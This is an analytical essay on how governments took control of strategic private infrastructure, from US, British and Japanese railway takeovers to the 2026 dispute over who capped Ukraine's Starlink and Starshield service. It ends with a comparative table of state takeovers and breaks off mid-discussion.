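On 1 March 1920, the US government returned the country's railways to their owners after 26 months of wartime control. Britain returned its railways in 1921 after a longer period of control, but nationalized them in 1948. Japan bought its main private lines in 1906 and 1907, just after a war, and kept them for eighty years.

### What made railways strategic

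Before 1914, European general staffs planned mobilization as a railway timetable that assigned each regiment to a train. A delay to one train could hold up all those behind it. In August 1914 about 2,150 German military trains crossed a single bridge at Cologne in just over two weeks, roughly one every ten minutes. The same lines supplied coal to factories and food to cities and ports, so a government could not simply clear them for soldiers.

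A railway network can also jam when every company on it acts sensibly. *Railroads and Government* (1922), by the Princeton economist Frank Dixon, describes how this happened in the United States. Railway companies competed to load freight with little regard for whether the terminal at the other end could unload it. Exporters often received their money as soon as the goods were on a wagon, so they had little reason to delay shipping. When a terminal filled up, loaded wagons stood on the tracks leading to it. A company could relieve the jam by sending freight over a competitor's emptier line, but the competitor would then earn the money.

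### How the American railways jammed

In August 1916 Congress added a sentence to an army spending bill that let the president take over any transport system in time of war. The railways tried to make a takeover unnecessary. On 11 April 1917, five days after the United States declared war on Germany, their executives promised to stop competing and work as one system, and they created a Railroads' War Board to coordinate the effort.

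The board moved troops well. By December the railways had carried almost 1.9 million men without seriously disrupting passenger services. But each company still handled its own customers' freight where it could, and the board did not order the eastern railways to pool all their facilities until 24 November. Cooperation was also legally risky, because US law forbade competing railways to share traffic or earnings. Congress could have suspended these rules, as Dixon points out, but the Justice Department spent 1917 inquiring into the companies' agreements.

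Government departments made the congestion worse. Even junior officials could put a priority tag on a shipment, and at times more than 80 per cent of rail freight was travelling under priority orders, which defeated their purpose. Then an exceptionally hard winter blocked the ports. All the congestion was east of Chicago.

The companies were short of money too. According to *Recent Economic Changes*, an American survey from the 1920s, falling income had forced most of them to cut back on new track and equipment after 1910. They now had to compete with the government's war loans for investors and with munitions factories for workers. By the end of 1917, railway managers were generally asking the government to run the railways as one system, according to *The Great Railroad War*, Railway Age's review of a recent history.

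### Wilson takes over

President Woodrow Wilson proclaimed federal control of the railways on 26 December 1917, and it began two days later. The United States Railroad Administration's *Public Acts, Proclamations by the President* (1919) contains the proclamation and a statement of his reasons. Wilson praised the War Board and said its difficulty was money. Running the railways as one system meant taking earnings from some companies, and the board had no power to compensate them. Several companies had already lost revenue by following its orders.

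Wilson put William McAdoo, the secretary of the treasury, in charge of the new Railroad Administration. At first the companies' boards and officers kept running the trains. McAdoo then appointed federal managers, mostly from the staff of the railways they would run, and made them resign their company posts. The managers were expected to put the national system before their old employers (Financial History, 2024). McAdoo sometimes passed over a railway's president for a subordinate whose loyalty he trusted more.

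McAdoo could do things the War Board could not. Under his permit system, a railway could not accept certain freight until the receiver could unload it, and Dixon thinks nothing else could have kept the war traffic moving. The Railroad Administration also cut passenger services by about a tenth. In Chicago, where as many as nineteen railways had served a single factory or district, it reduced the number of companies handling each delivery.

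### How the rent worked

Wilson had promised the owners fair payment, but only Congress could provide the money. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) allowed him to guarantee each company a yearly rent no higher than its average operating income over the three years to 30 June 1917. Operating income was roughly what remained after running costs and ordinary taxes, before interest and dividends.

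A railway that had earned $8 million, $12 million and $10 million in those three years would receive rent of $10 million a year. If it earned $13 million under federal control, the government would keep the extra $3 million, and if it earned only $4 million, the government would have to cover the $6 million shortfall. The company needed the president's approval to raise its dividend.

The government also had to return each railway in about the condition it had found it in. A company that rejected the terms could receive up to 90 per cent of its estimated rent while referees, and if necessary a court, settled the rest. Congress provided $500 million to cover any shortfall and buy equipment.

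The rents came to about $945 million a year, which critics thought far too generous, though Dixon disagrees. The three years included one poor year, one record year and one nearly as good. Britain had guaranteed its companies their net income for the last full year before it took control, and that rule would have given the American owners almost exactly the same amount.

An average could still be unfair to a particular company. The Southern Railway refused to sign because it had recently paid for improvements that had not yet increased its earnings. *American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars* (Pencavel, 2025) reports that 855 small railways protested to Congress that the government had left them out of the takeover, and therefore out of the compensation. Congress included them despite Wilson's objections. The Railroad Administration released most of the small lines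 in June 1918, but referees later decided that it owed them compensation for the first half of the year.

### Why the government lost so much money

Estimates of the loss depend on what they include. These are Dixon's figures, after payment of the rents.

| What the figure covers | Loss to the government |
|---|---|
| The large railways, January 1918 to February 1920 | $678 million |
| Everything the Railroad Administration ran, as estimated in 1920 | $900 million |
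| The same, with claims that came to light by 1921 | More than $1.2 billion |
| The same, with a six-month guarantee after the railways' return | At least $1.85 billion |

Defenders of federal control blamed the deficit on the government's decision to raise wages faster than rates, the prices railways charged customers. In 1918 the wage increases applied from 1 January, but the rate increases did not take effect until about July. Dixon attributes that year's entire deficit, about $200 million, to this delay.

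Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo, went further. He argued in his final report that private companies would have had to raise rates enough to keep their lenders' confidence, and that the public would then have paid more in higher rates than it actually paid in rates and taxes together. If so, much of the loss was a subsidy from taxpayers to people who used the railways. Nobody can check Hines's claim properly, because it depends on what private companies would have charged and spent. Dixon calls the comparison idle. He believes private operation would have been impossible during the war, and that most of the companies would barely have escaped bankruptcy, if at all.

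Low rates were probably only one of the problems after 1918. The government had introduced an eight-hour day with extra pay for overtime, and strikes in the steel and coal industries reduced traffic in late 1919. Dixon also blames the guaranteed rent, since a company received the same amount however badly its line performed. In March 1919, a Senate filibuster blocked $750 million for the Railroad Administration, which then had to postpone paying its bills.

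Measures of efficiency are mixed. The average load per wagon rose from 27.0 tons in 1917 to 29.1 in 1918, then fell to 27.8 in 1919. Dixon credits the War Board with starting the improvement. But the distance a wagon covered each day fell in both years, from 26.1 miles to 24.9 and then 23.1. The government maintained the locomotives well but returned the wagons and much of the track in worse condition. The owners' claims for poor maintenance were inflated, though. By July 1921 they had settled claims of $226 million for $68 million.

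During the Second World War, the government let the companies run the railways, except for about three weeks in the winter of 1943–44, when the army took nominal control to prevent a strike.

### The Plumb Plan and the return of the railways

In December 1918 McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control to test a unified system in peacetime. The idea had little public support because people were tired of wartime restrictions. Dixon thinks that under the extension the companies would have owed the government so much that it would have had to buy them.

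The railway unions wanted the US government to buy the railways. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, drafted a plan that Congress considered in 1919 as the Sims Bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan*. Under his plan, the government would lease the railways to a corporation with no shareholders. The president would appoint five of its fifteen directors, the workers would elect five, and the operating officials would choose the other five. The government and the employees would share any surplus equally. If the government's half exceeded 5 per cent of gross revenue, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, would have to reduce rates.

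Plumb did not want civil servants to run the railways, and he expected government operation to fail in a democracy. His critics worried more about the staff. The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) predicted that political parties would fight over railway jobs and that employees would set their own wages at the taxpayer's expense. The concern about wages was reasonable, since the workers and officials would together have had ten of the fifteen votes.

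The price was another obstacle. One contemporary estimate was $18 billion to $20 billion, when the federal debt was more than $25 billion. Supporters of nationalization replied that railway customers were already paying the interest and dividends on this capital. According to Dixon, the plan had almost no influence on Congress.

Congress gave the owners their railways back but tightened the rules. The *Transportation Act of 1920* defined wartime federal control as the "possession, use, control, and operation" of the railways, which did not include owning them. The Act required the regulator to set rates that would let the railways in each region earn about 5.5 per cent on the value of their property. A company that earned more than 6 per cent had to pay half the excess into a federal fund that lent to railways. Companies also needed the regulator's permission to issue new shares or bonds,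 and in an emergency the regulator could direct their wagons and traffic.

The government continued the guarantee for six months to help the companies recover. Thirty-nine of the large companies chose to risk operating without it.

### Britain returns its railways, then buys them

Britain had prepared much earlier, with an 1871 law that allowed the government to take possession of the railways in an emergency. The government had to renew its warrant every week and pay the companies full compensation. In 1912 it formed a Railway Executive Committee of the companies' general managers to plan for war. When war came in August 1914, the committee began running the network on the government's behalf. The companies kept their staff and shareholders, and the government guaranteed their net income at its 1913 level. American railways spent most of 1917 trying to improvise a similar arrangement without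 the legal authority.

British ministers considered nationalization after the war, and the bill that created the Ministry of Transport in 1919 originally included a power to buy the railways. They dropped that provision, and in August 1921 they returned the lines, paying £60 million to settle the companies' claims. But the Railways Act of that year forced about 120 companies to merge into four large ones, which began operating in 1923.

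The government took control again in September 1939, and once more the companies' managers ran the trains. This time the owners did not get their railways back. The Labour Party won the 1945 election after promising nationalization, and the state became the owner on 1 January 1948. Shareholders received government-guaranteed stock paying 3 per cent, in amounts based on the market prices of their shares.

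### Japan and Prussia buy their railways

The Japanese government opened the country's first railway in 1872, but could not afford to build fast enough and let private companies build much of the network. By 1905 they owned about two-thirds of it. The army disliked private ownership because a long troop movement might cross several companies' lines, each with its own wagons and timetable, and because officers feared that foreigners could buy shares and learn about military traffic. The war with Russia in 1904–05 strengthened the army's case. Civilian ministers also wanted a unified system, because cheaper freight would help Japan's exporters.

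The bill listed 32 companies. It passed the lower house on 16 March 1906 by 245 votes to 109, according to the Evening Star's *Japanese Railways* (1906). The upper house reduced the list to 17 and allowed up to ten years for the purchases. The government finished them by October 1907.

The law set the price of each railway at twenty times its average annual profit rate multiplied by its construction cost at the date of purchase. Officials calculated the rate as a percentage of construction costs, using the company's accounts from late 1902 to mid-1905. A railway that had cost 10 million yen and earned 8 per cent a year, or 800,000 yen, was therefore priced at 16 million yen.

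The government paid in bonds at 5 per cent interest, so 16 million yen in bonds earned the owners 800,000 yen a year, the same amount the railway had been earning. The owners exchanged an uncertain profit for a fixed income of the same size, which the state could pay from the railways' earnings as long as profits did not fall. Companies that had expanded recently did well under the formula, because it valued new track as if it would earn as much as the old.

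The 17 companies' lines had cost about 229 million yen to build, and the Japanese government planned to issue at least 421 million yen in bonds to buy them. Its formula used average past income to set a sale price, whereas American owners received rent based on a similar average.

Prussia had done something similar a generation earlier. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, first wanted the new German Empire to own the railways, but the other German states objected. Prussia instead began buying its own private lines in 1879, mostly with state bonds. The army gained a more unified network, and by the early twentieth century railway profits were one of the Prussian state's largest sources of income. Japan's state railway, by contrast, fell into deficit in 1964 and never recovered, and the government broke it up and privatized it in 1987.

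### Why the outcomes differed

Whether the government had planned to own the railways explains most of these outcomes. Japan and Prussia bought their lines in peacetime and intended to keep them. The US Congress declared the Federal Control Act an emergency measure that did not settle future policy, and it limited federal control to 21 months after a peace treaty. That period had not begun when Wilson returned the railways, because the United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, but he was free to return them at any time. Supporters of public ownership needed a new law to keep them, as the Navy had when it tried to keep control of radio.

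Britain took control of its railways under much the same emergency arrangement in both world wars. It returned them after the first but kept them after the second, because the government then had a large majority and had promised to nationalize them.

State finances explain less than one might expect. Japan had borrowed heavily to fight Russia, and Britain was desperately short of money in 1948, yet both could buy their railways by paying in bonds instead of cash. The United States had far better credit and could have done the same. Railway profits may have mattered more, although Britain bought its railways when they were in poor financial shape. Japanese lines were earning roughly 9 per cent on their construction costs, judging by the planned bond issue, so the purchase looked affordable. American taxpayers had just watched their government lose money running trains for two years.

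The owners' political strength seems to have affected the price and terms more than the decision itself. Japan's foreign minister, Kato Takaaki, resigned in protest at the 1906 bill. He had married into the family that controlled Mitsubishi, a large investor in railways. The purchase went ahead, but on terms that few shareholders could call confiscation, and some had asked the state to buy them out during earlier slumps. In the United States, insurance companies and savings banks held many railway bonds, and Dixon credits their association with much of the 1920 Act's section on rates. The owners' influence probably also helped to defeat the Plumb Plan, though the plan had so little support outside the unions that it might have failed anyway.

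Keeping the managers in place made it easier to return the railways. American and British companies still had their boards, shareholders and most of their staff when government control ended, so they could take the railways back. Even so, after only 26 months of control, scattered wagons and national wage agreements made it difficult to separate the American companies, and Dixon doubts that they could have recovered their independence after another five years. Keeping the managers also made nationalization easier. British railwaymen who had run the network for the government until the end of 1947 continued to run it for its new public owner from 1 January 1948. The Japanese state had run its own railways since 1872, so it could absorb the private companies' employees into an experienced organization.

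## Who controls Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?

Ukraine cannot take over Starlink as a government might take over a railway, by putting its own managers in charge of the staff, because SpaceX runs the network from the United States and can alter service in Ukraine by changing software settings. The US government is in a much stronger position, since SpaceX is an American company and the Pentagon is a major customer. But when Ukraine's drones lost their connections in October 2026, the US defence secretary and secretary of state said such decisions were up to SpaceX, while Elon Musk said they were up to the government.

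### How the service works

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna small enough to fit on a vehicle or a large drone. It exchanges signals with a satellite about 550 kilometres up, which passes the data to a ground station, either directly or through other satellites. Satellites this low add very little delay, which matters to a pilot steering a drone by video. But each one crosses the sky in minutes, so the network needs thousands.

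Each terminal works out its own position, and SpaceX's software checks whether it may connect there. The company can therefore refuse service within a chosen area, a practice known as geofencing. The Spokesman-Review reports that SpaceX used geofencing to restrict where Starlink worked along Ukraine's front lines. Similar checks can cut off a terminal that moves too fast or is missing from an approved list. SpaceX can impose these limits remotely, and soldiers may learn of a new one only when the connection fails.

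Starshield has stronger encryption than commercial Starlink, but CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* explains that both run on the same satellites. The Pentagon has also bought some Starshield satellites, so the name can refer to either the encrypted service or the satellites the Pentagon owns.

| Service | Satellites | Who owns the satellites | Who can set limits |
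|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Starlink | SpaceX's main constellation | SpaceX | SpaceX, under its terms of service |
| Starshield service, as used in Ukraine | The same constellation | SpaceX | Disputed: the US government buys the service, and SpaceX operates it |
| Dedicated Starshield satellites | Separate craft for spying and missile-warning communications | US government | The US government, at least on paper |

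Musk wrote in October 2026 that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government". This describes the dedicated Starshield satellites, but Ukraine's service uses SpaceX's own commercial ones. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made this distinction in a letter to Musk a month later. He wrote that the US government buys Ukraine's service under a contract, and that using commercial satellites to provide it does not entitle SpaceX to change it unilaterally (Himes, 2026).

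Ukrainian troops mostly use Starlink to talk and send data. Their drone pilots use Starshield to intercept Russian attack drones and to hit depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to Cook.

### A gift with limits

SpaceX paid only part of the cost of the early service. In September 2022 it told the Pentagon that other donors, including the American and Polish governments, had paid for or subsidised about 85 per cent of the terminals in Ukraine. SpaceX was covering most of the monthly service, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next year, and asked the Pentagon to take over the bill. In October Musk said he could not pay "indefinitely", then abruptly changed his mind. By 2023 Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals, many of them in hospitals, businesses and aid organisations.

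Musk's refusal to support the attack on Sevastopol became public in September 2023 through an inaccurate account. CNN, citing a new biography by Walter Isaacson, reported that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet (Snopes, 2023). Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and "did not deactivate anything" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had turned down their urgent request to extend it. The drones lost their connection in both versions, but in the corrected one Musk declined to help with the attack rather than sabotaging it.

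In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered existing Starlink service cut off over part of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order, and Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* repeats their account of a senior engineer telling colleagues, "We have to do this." At least a hundred terminals went offline. Drones and artillery lost their links, and the shutdown hurt a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, according to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report. Reuters's sources thought Musk feared that further Ukrainian gains would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors, according to 2LT's copy of the Reuters article.

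People still confuse the Crimea and Kherson episodes. In November 2026, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk about earlier restrictions "near Crimea" but cited the Reuters investigation of the Kherson shutdown.

### What the Pentagon bought

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. That September the US Space Force gave SpaceX its first Starshield contract, worth up to $70 million. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had arranged for about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to use Starshield. The purchases gave the US government an enforceable agreement, which nobody had in 2022.

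They also addressed a complaint from Congress. After the Crimea story broke, Senator Jack Reed, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, promised an inquiry and said no private citizen could "have the last word" on US national security (Fortune, 2023). The senators who wrote to Musk in 2026 say the government developed and bought Starshield partly to have communications it controlled itself.

Ukraine gained some influence over Starlink in February 2026. Russian units had been using Starlink terminals obtained through intermediaries, and some had put them on attack drones. Ukraine put its own terminals on an approved list and SpaceX blocked the others, which cut off many Russian units at once. This worked because Ukraine and SpaceX both wanted to stop Russian units from using Starlink.

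That spring SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over the price of connecting American attack drones during the war with Iran. In the summer President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had to ask for the service to work inside Russia as well, because Ukraine could now specify which terminals were its own but not where they would work.

### Ten days in October

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian Starshield terminals on fast-moving platforms began losing their connections, and some drones stopped in mid-flight and fell. By 15 October the terminals worked in motion again, but only up to 160 kilometres an hour (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). The cap roughly halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. Zelenskyy said on 19 October that equipment was cutting out at speeds from 130 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the part of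 the front.

Relations with Washington were already bad. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, President Trump's envoys had complained about Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections. The Straits Times reported that American officials privately threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches. The dispute gave the White House a possible motive, but the timing does not prove that it acted on that motive.

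On 22 October Trump said the service was back at full speed. Ukrainian officials disagreed the next day, and a senior European official also said the cap was still in place. Full speed returned overnight, and on 24 October Zelenskyy announced that speeds were "where they need to be".

The damage is hard to measure. The senators' letter says Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks while the restrictions lasted, but the article it cites gives about that many bombs and drones for a single week. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that Ukraine would have stopped without the restrictions.

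### Who gave the order?

The main public statements appear in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) and *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026). The table relies on summaries of two important newspaper investigations. *Musk suggested limiting Ukraine’s Starlink to Trump* (The New Voice of Ukraine) summarizes The Telegraph's investigation, and *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (Meduza, 2026) summarizes The Wall Street Journal's.

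| Who | Account of the October limits |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield. SpaceX restricted only commercial Starlink. |
| President Trump | He did not order the limits and did not think Musk had. He later said of the service, "he put it back". |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Washington ordered nothing and changed nothing. The provider may make such decisions under its terms of service. |
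| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Nobody at the White House ordered a slowdown. Access to Starlink is up to SpaceX. |
| Zelenskyy | The US government imposed the limits and SpaceX carried them out. |
| Reuters' sources, 15 October | The order came from inside the White House, and Pentagon leaders received a message about it. |
| The Telegraph's sources, 16 October | Musk proposed the slowdown to Trump. One source said Trump agreed. |
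| The Wall Street Journal's sources, 20 October | Musk ordered the limits. The sources disagreed about whether he had discussed them with Trump first. |
| CNN's source, 20 November | SpaceX executives and defence officials told lawmakers that the idea came from the White House. |

The existence of the limits is well established. The White House first called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and Trump said on 16 October that the service was the same as ever, but his later remark that Musk "put it back" makes sense only if something had changed. SpaceX's systems probably applied the limits, since the company operates the network and, even in Zelenskyy's version, SpaceX applied them. The dispute is over who decided on the limits and whether the contract allowed them.

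On 24 October, Musk admitted limiting commercial Starlink, but he still said the government controlled any changes to Starshield, the service Ukraine was mainly complaining about. KSL's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* reports that he accused Ukraine's military of breaking the terms of service by using commercial Starlink for lethal drone strikes, and wrote, "That loophole was closed last week." Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, replied that existing restrictions already prevented Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- and long-range strikes. If he is right, closing the Starlink loophole cannot explain why Starshield drones slowed down.

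Rubio said on 17 October that the Ukrainian terminals did not have access to the Starshield package at the time, h.ua reports. In that case they might have come under SpaceX's ordinary terms, as Hegseth suggested. But Himes describes a change to a Starshield service that the government had paid for. And if Ukraine's terminals had lost their Starshield access, somebody must have removed it, which still leaves the question of who controls the service.

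The anonymous accounts can be partly reconciled. Musk could have suggested the limits, someone in the White House could have agreed, and the Pentagon could then have received its message. This is roughly the Telegraph's version, and one of its sources said of Musk and the administration that "they were both in it". This sequence would also explain why different officials saw different parts of the decision. The Wall Street Journal's reporting fits less well. Its sources describe confusion inside the administration and say that, after the uproar began, SpaceX contacted the White House to agree on a statement that they had coordinated. That could mean the coordination was invented afterwards.

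Most of the people commenting have an interest in who is held responsible, since SpaceX would benefit if the government gave the order and the administration would benefit if SpaceX acted alone. Some kind of joint decision seems most likely, but the evidence for it is still a handful of unnamed sources. The contract might show who had the authority, but h.ua reports that most of the terms of Ukraine's access are classified.

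### The cap comes back

On 12 November Zelenskyy reported new disruptions along the whole front line and in Russian-occupied territory. He called them "systematic speed restrictions" and said two days later that they had lasted five days. The reported limit was again about 161 kilometres an hour. SpaceX said it had introduced no new restrictions and, according to Zelenskyy, blamed a technical issue.

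The limit was at the same speed as October's and was tied to particular areas, so it looks more like a setting than a random fault, though somebody could have applied it by mistake. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine's government and soldiers, but Himes's letter of 20 November gives some outside support. In it, he said he understood that SpaceX had restored only "some of the Starshield service" and asked which parts of Ukraine had it.

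Zelenskyy also objected to the cap applying over occupied land, arguing that restricting service there came close to recognising that the land was no longer Ukraine's. The cap also slows Ukraine's interceptors over occupied territory, which makes it harder to shoot down Russian drones before they reach Ukrainian cities.

On 2 December, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Zelenskyy said the cap was still hampering interceptors over occupied territory, and that NATO could not tell who was responsible.

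### SpaceX's side

SpaceX has a reasonable case for keeping commercial Starlink out of weapons. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had been glad to connect Ukraine, but that Starlink was "never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement" (Fortune, 2023). Using Starlink in weapons could lead Russia to treat the satellites as military targets, and could make other governments warier of letting SpaceX sell internet access in their countries.

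Musk said that switching on coverage for the attack on the Russian fleet would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". The Biden administration had similar worries about escalation, which were part of the reason it was withholding long-range missiles from Ukraine in 2022. Unlike Musk, however, the administration had to answer for its judgement to Congress, which could question officials, and to voters, who could replace the president.

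The company also gave Ukraine satellite internet faster than any government could have. Musk told The New York Times on 18 November 2026 that no private individual had helped Ukraine more than he had (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Musk says no private individual has helped Ukraine more than he has*), and he may well be right. He has also said that Ukraine would have lost without Starlink.

These arguments are much weaker for Starshield. SpaceX developed it for governments and national security, the US government pays for the Ukrainian service, and a ban on military use would make little sense. SpaceX could still object to particular uses if its contract gives it that right. In October it did not publicly cite such a clause, and Musk's position was that the government set the limits.

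### What Congress can threaten

On 15 October nine senators led by Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors had contributed to the disruption. In their letter of 13 November, members of the Foreign Relations Committee told Musk to preserve contracts, network logs, configuration changes and messages with the White House. They also asked him to say, by 30 November, who had approved each restriction and under what authority. The logs could be more useful than further interviews, because they normally show when a network's settings were changed and who changed them.

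Himes had more leverage, because he was due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027. His staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times and received no substantive reply. He warned Musk that he would find it hard to keep supporting funding for the government-owned systems SpaceX was developing. According to CNN, he wrote in a classified message to the director of national intelligence that the committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control". He could use the annual intelligence bill to ring-fence the money, withholding it until SpaceX met certain conditions. Congress had imposed no such restriction by late November, and it was unclear whether Himes had the votes.

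Himes has threatened to withhold money over a service that runs on SpaceX's own satellites, but the money he can most easily withhold would pay for satellites that the government owns. If he cut it for long, the government could end up relying more on SpaceX's commercial network.

It would also be hard to punish SpaceX without hurting the Pentagon. The company carried out about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025, and its Starlink satellites made up roughly two-thirds of all working satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned it 28 of 54 upcoming national security launches, a share worth about $5.9 billion. SpaceX was also building a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office under a contract Reuters valued at $1.8 billion.

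Trump had already learned how hard it would be for the government to drop SpaceX. During a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, he suggested saving money by ending the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. Trump did not carry out his threat either, and by October 2026 Musk was again his ally and one of the Republican Party's largest donors.

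### The search for substitutes

Europe had nothing ready to replace Starlink. The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) reports that experts considered OneWeb, the closest European-owned alternative, unsuitable for the front line. OneWeb has only about 650 satellites, in much higher orbits than Starlink's, and Ukraine would need new terminals to use it. The European Union is planning a secure network, IRIS², with around 290 satellites, but does not expect full service until about 2030.

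Ukraine is starting much smaller. OBRIA NANO, the first satellite for its own communications network, went into orbit on 1 October 2026, less than two weeks before the restrictions began. The Ukrainian defence company HIMERA and the Danish satellite maker GomSpace announced on 27 October that their tests had succeeded. Averre (2026) points out in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that a SpaceX rocket launched the satellite, and doubts that the planned network will ever approach Starlink's size.

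Other countries are spending more. Canada has signed a 2.3 billion Canadian dollar contract supporting Telesat's Lightspeed network, which *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes as a possible reserve for Ukraine. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by 1 December Ukrainian forces were finding ways around the limits while NATO allies looked for their own systems. The new networks may eventually strengthen governments' bargaining position, but none could take over Ukraine's front-line traffic that winter.

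### How much control the two governments have gained

The United States has more control than it had in 2022. It now has a contract, pays for the service and owns some satellites. If Reuters' sources are right, it can also have the Ukrainian service slowed with a message from the White House, though nobody will admit to having done so. But if Musk acted alone, the contract failed its first serious public test, because it did not keep SpaceX from changing the service. By early December the government had announced no penalty against SpaceX, so either its officials did not regard the change as a breach or they did not want to enforce the contract.

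Congress has gained little so far. It funds the service, but seven weeks after the first restrictions, it still had not been told publicly who ordered them.

Ukraine depends on the network the most but has gained the least control over it. It can identify its own terminals, which helped it cut off service to Russian units in February 2026. In October it had to appeal to both Musk and Washington, and when full speed returned, its defence minister credited "direct dialogue" and Zelenskyy's diplomacy. The November cap suggests that these efforts won Ukraine a reprieve but no lasting right to the service.

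## What makes governments step in?

By December 2026 Ukraine had relied on SpaceX's satellites for more than four years, and the US government still controlled the service mainly through a contract. Earlier governments waited between about a year and almost two centuries before taking over a capability they depended on.

In the table, "takeover" includes temporary control. The dates for dependence are judgements. Each marks an early sign, such as a charter, a bailout or a failed purchase bill, that officials knew the state could not easily do without the company. A dash means the step did not happen or has no clear date.

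| Case | Dependence clear | First supervision | Takeover | Immediate trigger | Means | Years from dependence to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1772 | 1767 (dividends), 1773 (government) | 1858 | Rebellion in the Company's army | Loan terms, Board of Control, transfer to the Crown | 86 |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | – | 1796 | Revolution, near-bankruptcy | State committee replaced the directors | 194 |
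| Hudson's Bay Company | 1860s | – | 1870 | Fear of US expansion, demand for land | Purchase | Up to 10 |
| Royal Niger Company | 1886 | 1886, very light | 1899 | Rivalry with France | Revoked charter, purchase | 13 |
| British South Africa Company | 1889 | By 1898 | 1923–24 | Lost land claim, settlers' vote | Negotiated payment | 34 |
| Executive Outcomes | – | 1998 | – | Worry about foreign policy | Licensing law | – |
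| Blackwater | 2000s, on the industry | 2004 (courts), 2008 (contracts) | – | Nisour Square killings | Contract rules, prosecutions | – |
| Wagner | 2022 | Early 2023 | 2023 | End of the Bakhmut battle, then mutiny | Compulsory contracts, disarmament, replacement force | 1 |
| Marconi's British coast stations | 1900 | 1904 | 1909 | Fear of a private monopoly | Licensing, treaty, purchase | 9 |
| US wireless stations | 1914 | 1912 | 1917 | Entry into the war | Requisition, some purchases | 3 |
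| US railways | 1916 | Peacetime rate regulation | 1917 | Wartime congestion | Requisition | 1 |
| British railways | 1871 | 1912 | 1914, 1948 | Outbreak of war, then an election | Requisition, later purchase | 43, 77 |
| Japanese private railways | 1891 | – | 1906–07 | Recent war with Russia | Compulsory purchase | 15 |
| Starlink and Starshield | 2022 | 2023 | – | SpaceX's request for payment | Contract, government-owned satellites | – |

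A long gap before a government steps in does not always mean it was reluctant. Britain gave itself the power to requisition railways in 1871 and had no need to use it until 1914. In Japan, the cabinet was willing long before parliament. The lower house rejected a railway nationalization bill in 1891, fifteen years before one passed (Bogart 2008, *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*).

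Governments often began supervising a company for one reason and took over from it for another. Britain put the East India Company under supervision because of its debts, and ended its rule in response to a rebellion. It appointed a resident commissioner to oversee the British South Africa Company after the Jameson Raid, but the company gave up governing because it had lost its claim to the land.

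### Five explanations

War is the best predictor of when governments will requisition private assets. The US Navy took over wireless stations the day after the declaration of war, and Britain took control of its railways at the start of both world wars. In each case the legislature had already passed the necessary law. Permanent takeovers are much less closely tied to war. Britain bought Marconi's coast stations in peacetime, and Canada bought the Hudson's Bay Company's territory in peacetime too, while the United States returned the railways it had taken over in wartime. War can also protect a company. Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter with little opposition in 1793, just after war with France began, and Russia moved against Wagner only after Bakhmut had fallen.

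Financial failure mostly explains why governments step in when they do. A company that runs out of money has to ask the government for help, and the government can then set terms. This fits the East India Company in 1773, although British ministers had wanted a share of Bengal's revenue for years before the Company needed a loan. It also fits the Dutch company in 1796 and partly fits the American railways, which were short of money in 1917. Bogart adds a bankrupt Brazilian railway that the state of São Paulo bought in 1905. But the Royal Niger Company was paying regular dividends when Britain revoked its charter, and Japan's private railways were profitable. Governments can also cause the financial trouble. Italy nationalized the Upper Italy Railway Company in 1875 after taxing it heavily for three years. The historian Albert Schram, whom Bogart cites, thinks the taxes were meant to weaken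 the company so that the state could take it over.

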